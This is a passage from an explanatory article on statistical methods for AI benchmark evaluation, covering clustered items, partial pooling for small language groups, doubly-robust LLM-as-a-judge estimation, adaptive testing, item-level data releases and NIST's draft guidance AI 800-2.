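These steps treat every item as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose instead that the 1,000 items are 100 questions, each translated into ten languages. If the results for different versions of a question have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the plain average is larger than for 1,000 unrelated items by a factor of

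1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of versions. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5.5, and the true margin is 4.4 points instead of 1.9. Miller's standard errors for MGSM, with and without this grouping, imply a correlation of about 0.28 between the versions of a problem.

Because versions of the same question are related, the evaluator draws 100 questions with replacement and takes all ten versions of each. Reworded variants of an item, questions about the same passage and bug reports from the same project also need to be drawn together. Keeping the versions together also gives the correct margin of error for the difference in scores between two languages. That margin is usually narrower than it would be with unrelated items, because a hard question tends to lower the score in both languages.

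The bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are few groups to resample, so an interval from resampling the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified would be rough at best.

A bootstrap resample can contain only items from the original test. If the test has no questions in Somali, none of the 10,000 resamples will have any either, so the interval won't reflect uncertainty about the model's accuracy in Somali. The bootstrap also understates uncertainty for very small groups. If a model gets all five of a group's questions right, it scores 100 percent in every resample and the interval has no width, even though a model with a true accuracy of 55 percent would get all five right about one time in 20.

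### Borrowing information for small groups

Suppose the model scores 70 percent on 20 questions in one language and averages 90 percent over all of them. The low score could be a real weakness or bad luck. Partial pooling combines it with the average:

pooled estimate = λ_g · a_g + (1 − λ_g) · ā

λ_g = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n_g)

Here ā is the average over all groups, τ² is the variance of the groups' true accuracies, and σ²/n_g is the variance that chance adds to the score of a group with n_g items. If true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points and σ² is 0.09, then for a group with 20 items λ_g is 0.0025/(0.0025 + 0.0045), or 0.36, and the pooled estimate is 83 percent. With 384 items, λ_g would be 0.91 and the estimate 72 percent, because the overall average counts for less when the group has more items. With 20 items, the pooled estimate has a margin of error of about 8 points, compared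 with 13 for the group's score alone.

That extra precision comes from assuming that the evaluator has no reason, before seeing the results, to expect this group to do worse than the others. This is false for languages, since models tend to do worse in those with little digital text. The evaluator can include the amount of text in the calculation, so that the estimate moves towards the typical score for languages with similar amounts. A mixed model that treats the groups as random effects can do this in one step.

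The usual version also assumes that the true accuracies follow a bell curve. If true accuracy is about 92 percent in nine languages and 70 percent in a tenth, pooling pulls the estimate for the tenth towards the others and may hide the problem the city most needs to know about. The evaluator should therefore report the raw score next to the pooled one and collect more items for any group that looks weak.

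The formula even produces an estimate for a language with no items. When n_g is zero, λ_g is also zero, so the estimate is the overall average of 90 percent, with a margin of about 10 points. This margin reflects the uncertainty better than a bootstrap interval that ignores the language, but the estimate is a guess based on the other nine languages and could be badly wrong for Somali.

### Reweighting data from the wrong population

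When the data already exist, evaluators can't choose how much comes from each group. They usually correct for this by weighting each result by its group's share of the target population divided by that group's share of the data. Suppose people over 60 make up half of a chatbot's users but gave only 50 of 1,000 ratings. Each of their ratings gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and each of the others gets 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53.

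Unequal weights cost precision. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

which gives 190 in this example, so the 1,000 ratings are worth about as much as 190 from the right population. Reweighting also assumes that the 50 older people who gave ratings resemble other older users. It can't help at all if the data contain none.

Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address a harder version of this problem, in which some raters also quit before finishing. They supplement the human ratings with persona ratings, which they get by instructing a language model to judge answers as a person of a certain age, sex or background would. These ratings are cheap but inaccurate. In one dataset, the correlation between persona ratings and human ratings was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini.

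The estimate has two parts:

θ̂ = (1/N_t) Σ_i μ̂_i + (1/N_s) Σ_j α̂_j · (Y_j − μ̂_j)

The first sum runs over N_t cases from the target population, which have no human ratings. For each one, a program trained on the existing human ratings predicts the rating a person would give, μ̂_i. The program uses the persona rating and details of the rater and the answer. The second sum runs over the N_s cases in the existing data and corrects the predictions. Y_j is the actual human rating, and α̂_j is a weight that is larger for kinds of case that are rare in the data or whose raters often quit. Raters who quit get a weight of zero.

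In an invented example, younger people give an average rating of 4 and older people an average of 2. The target population is half of each, so its average rating is 3.0. But 80 percent of the available raters are younger, and all the raters finish, so the plain average of their ratings is 3.6. Weighting each younger person's rating by 0.625 and each older person's by 2.5 brings the average to 3.0.

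| Predictions | Weights | First part | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (3.6 for everyone) | Right | 3.6 | −0.6 | 3.0 |
| Right | Wrong (1 for everyone) | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Wrong (3.6 for everyone) | Wrong (1 for everyone) | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |

Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because only one of the two, the predictions or the weights, has to be right. In practice neither is perfect, and the exact condition is that the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√N_t as the data grow. Good weights can therefore make up for fairly rough predictions.

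Guerdan and colleagues tested how often the method's 95 percent intervals contained the true average. On DICES, a set of 300 chatbot conversations that people rated for harmfulness, the intervals contained it 86 percent of the time, averaged over the conditions tested, compared with 40 percent for the best earlier method. Intervals from the persona ratings alone, or from the plain average of the human ratings, essentially never contained it. In two tests with simulated ratings, the new method reached 93 and 100 percent. The improvement is large, but the result on DICES is still short of 95 percent, and DICES is the only one of the three datasets with ratings from people.

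The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics rate the same answer alike, on average, in the data and in the target population. This assumption cannot be checked from these data alone. If older people who do online rating work are more at ease with technology than the city's older residents, the estimate based on their ratings will be off even with perfect weights. Guerdan and colleagues' equations also cover the average for a single group, but their experiments estimated the average for the whole target population, so it is less clear how well the method works for small groups.

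### Adaptive tests can leave out subgroups

Testing a model on 3,840 items every few days during training is expensive. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost by choosing different items for each model as the test proceeds, much as some computer-based school exams do.

They first used the results of 102 language models to estimate two properties of each item j. One is its difficulty, b_j. The other is its discrimination, a_j, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model with ability θ then gets the item right with probability

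p_j = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ − b_j)))

The item's Fisher information, which measures how much the answer would help to locate θ, is

I_j = a_j² · p_j(1 − p_j)

After each answer, the program re-estimates θ and picks the unused item that gives the most information about it. Among equally discriminating items, this is the one where the model's chance of answering correctly is closest to 50%.

The team tested the method on versions of six models saved at different points in training, using six benchmarks. When the method used 100 items, a model's rank on one benchmark differed by 8.7 places on average from its rank on another test of the same skill, compared with 16.9 places for 100 random items. Its scores also fluctuated less than a third as much from one saved version to the next. With 500 items, the average rank differences were close, at 8.3 places for the method and 9.1 for random items,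 but the method's scores still fluctuated about half as much. The method is therefore well suited to tracking a model during training.

Adaptive testing is much less suited to finding weak subgroups, because it places each model on a single scale of ability for the whole benchmark. Suppose some models that are weak overall are good at Somali. Results on Somali questions then track general ability only loosely, so those questions have low discrimination. At its most informative, a question with a discrimination of 2 has an information value of 1, while one with a discrimination of 0.5 has a value of 0.06. The program would rarely pick the Somali questions, and the model's final score would contain little evidence about its performance in Somali.

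One of the method's main benefits is that the same preference helps it avoid faulty questions, which also tend to have low discrimination. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions in the 100-item sets it selected from MMLU, compared with 0.75 in random selections. But a question can also have low discrimination because it measures a skill in which models rank differently, and the selection rule does not distinguish between the two cases. Each subgroup could in principle have its own ability scale, but the team got worse results when it tried scales with several dimensions.

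An evaluator could set a minimum number of items for each language, as designers of adaptive exams often do for topics. Splitting 100 items evenly across ten languages ensures that every language is tested, but with only ten items each, the margin of error for a language is nearly 19 points if the model gets 90 percent right. Adaptive selection also favours questions that the model is likely to get wrong about half the time, so the plain percentage of right answers no longer estimates accuracy for the population. A developer could use the short adaptive test during training and the stratified one for models that are close to release.

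### Reporting the worst group, the spread and the items

The lowest group score is the most useful single addition to an average, but chance tends to push it below that group's true accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 90 percent in each of ten languages and it is tested on 100 items in each, the lowest score will average about 85 percent, and the gap between the highest and lowest scores will average about 9 points. Retesting the lowest-scoring language on new items removes this bias, as it does for a group found by searching.

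For the spread, the evaluator can subtract the part that chance explains:

τ² ≈ variance of the group scores − average of σ_g²/n_g

If the ten scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and each has a standard error of 3, the estimated standard deviation of the true accuracies is √(25 − 9), or 4 points. With only ten groups, this estimate is imprecise and should be reported with an interval.

Another city with a different mix of languages could reweight the ten scores for its own residents. To regroup the results by topic, it would need the score on each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* presents a common format for item-level records and an archive that uses it, OpenEval. The archive contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Each record stores the original item separately from the text the model received, along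 with the model's settings, so researchers can study the context as well as the question. Coverage ranges from 11 models for some datasets to 252 for others.

Published items are more likely to end up in training data, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces this risk. For a private test, the evaluator could publish each item's group labels, context and score without its text. Outsiders could then recalculate and reweight every group score, but they couldn't check whether the questions and marking were sound.

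### NIST's draft guidance

On 30 January 2026, NIST released an initial draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests, and took comments until 31 March. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST does not appear to have finalised it by early December 2026.

The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 covers some of what a test needs to show variation. It includes the advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", as quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The draft also lists measuring worst-case behaviour and releasing transcripts as emerging practices, and it warns that an analysis may not account for variation in prompt format or task conditions.

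The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make repeated runs and reworded prompts basic requirements. They ran 14 leading models five times on each task and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while an overall measure of reliability barely improved. Running each task five times is a good way to measure consistency, but adding new items would usually do more to reduce the margin of error for a small group.

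In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the American civil rights organisation National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations urged NIST to recommend separate results for each legally protected class when an AI system will affect areas such as housing, lending or health care. NFHA had tried out the draft guidance by testing whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending homes to buyers. It concluded that even a well-run evaluation can miss the most important harms if its objectives don't mention civil rights. NFHA staff also had to read the raw data to find invented content and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed.

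Separate results for each class would be feasible for many tests, especially those that can reuse the same items with different labels. Testing every combination of classes would be impractical because the letter names seven characteristics, including race, religion and disability, and even two categories for each would produce 128 combinations.

In August 2026, NIST released a draft of another document, AI 200-2, to guide organisations that want to design their own tests, with comments open until 6 October. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives.
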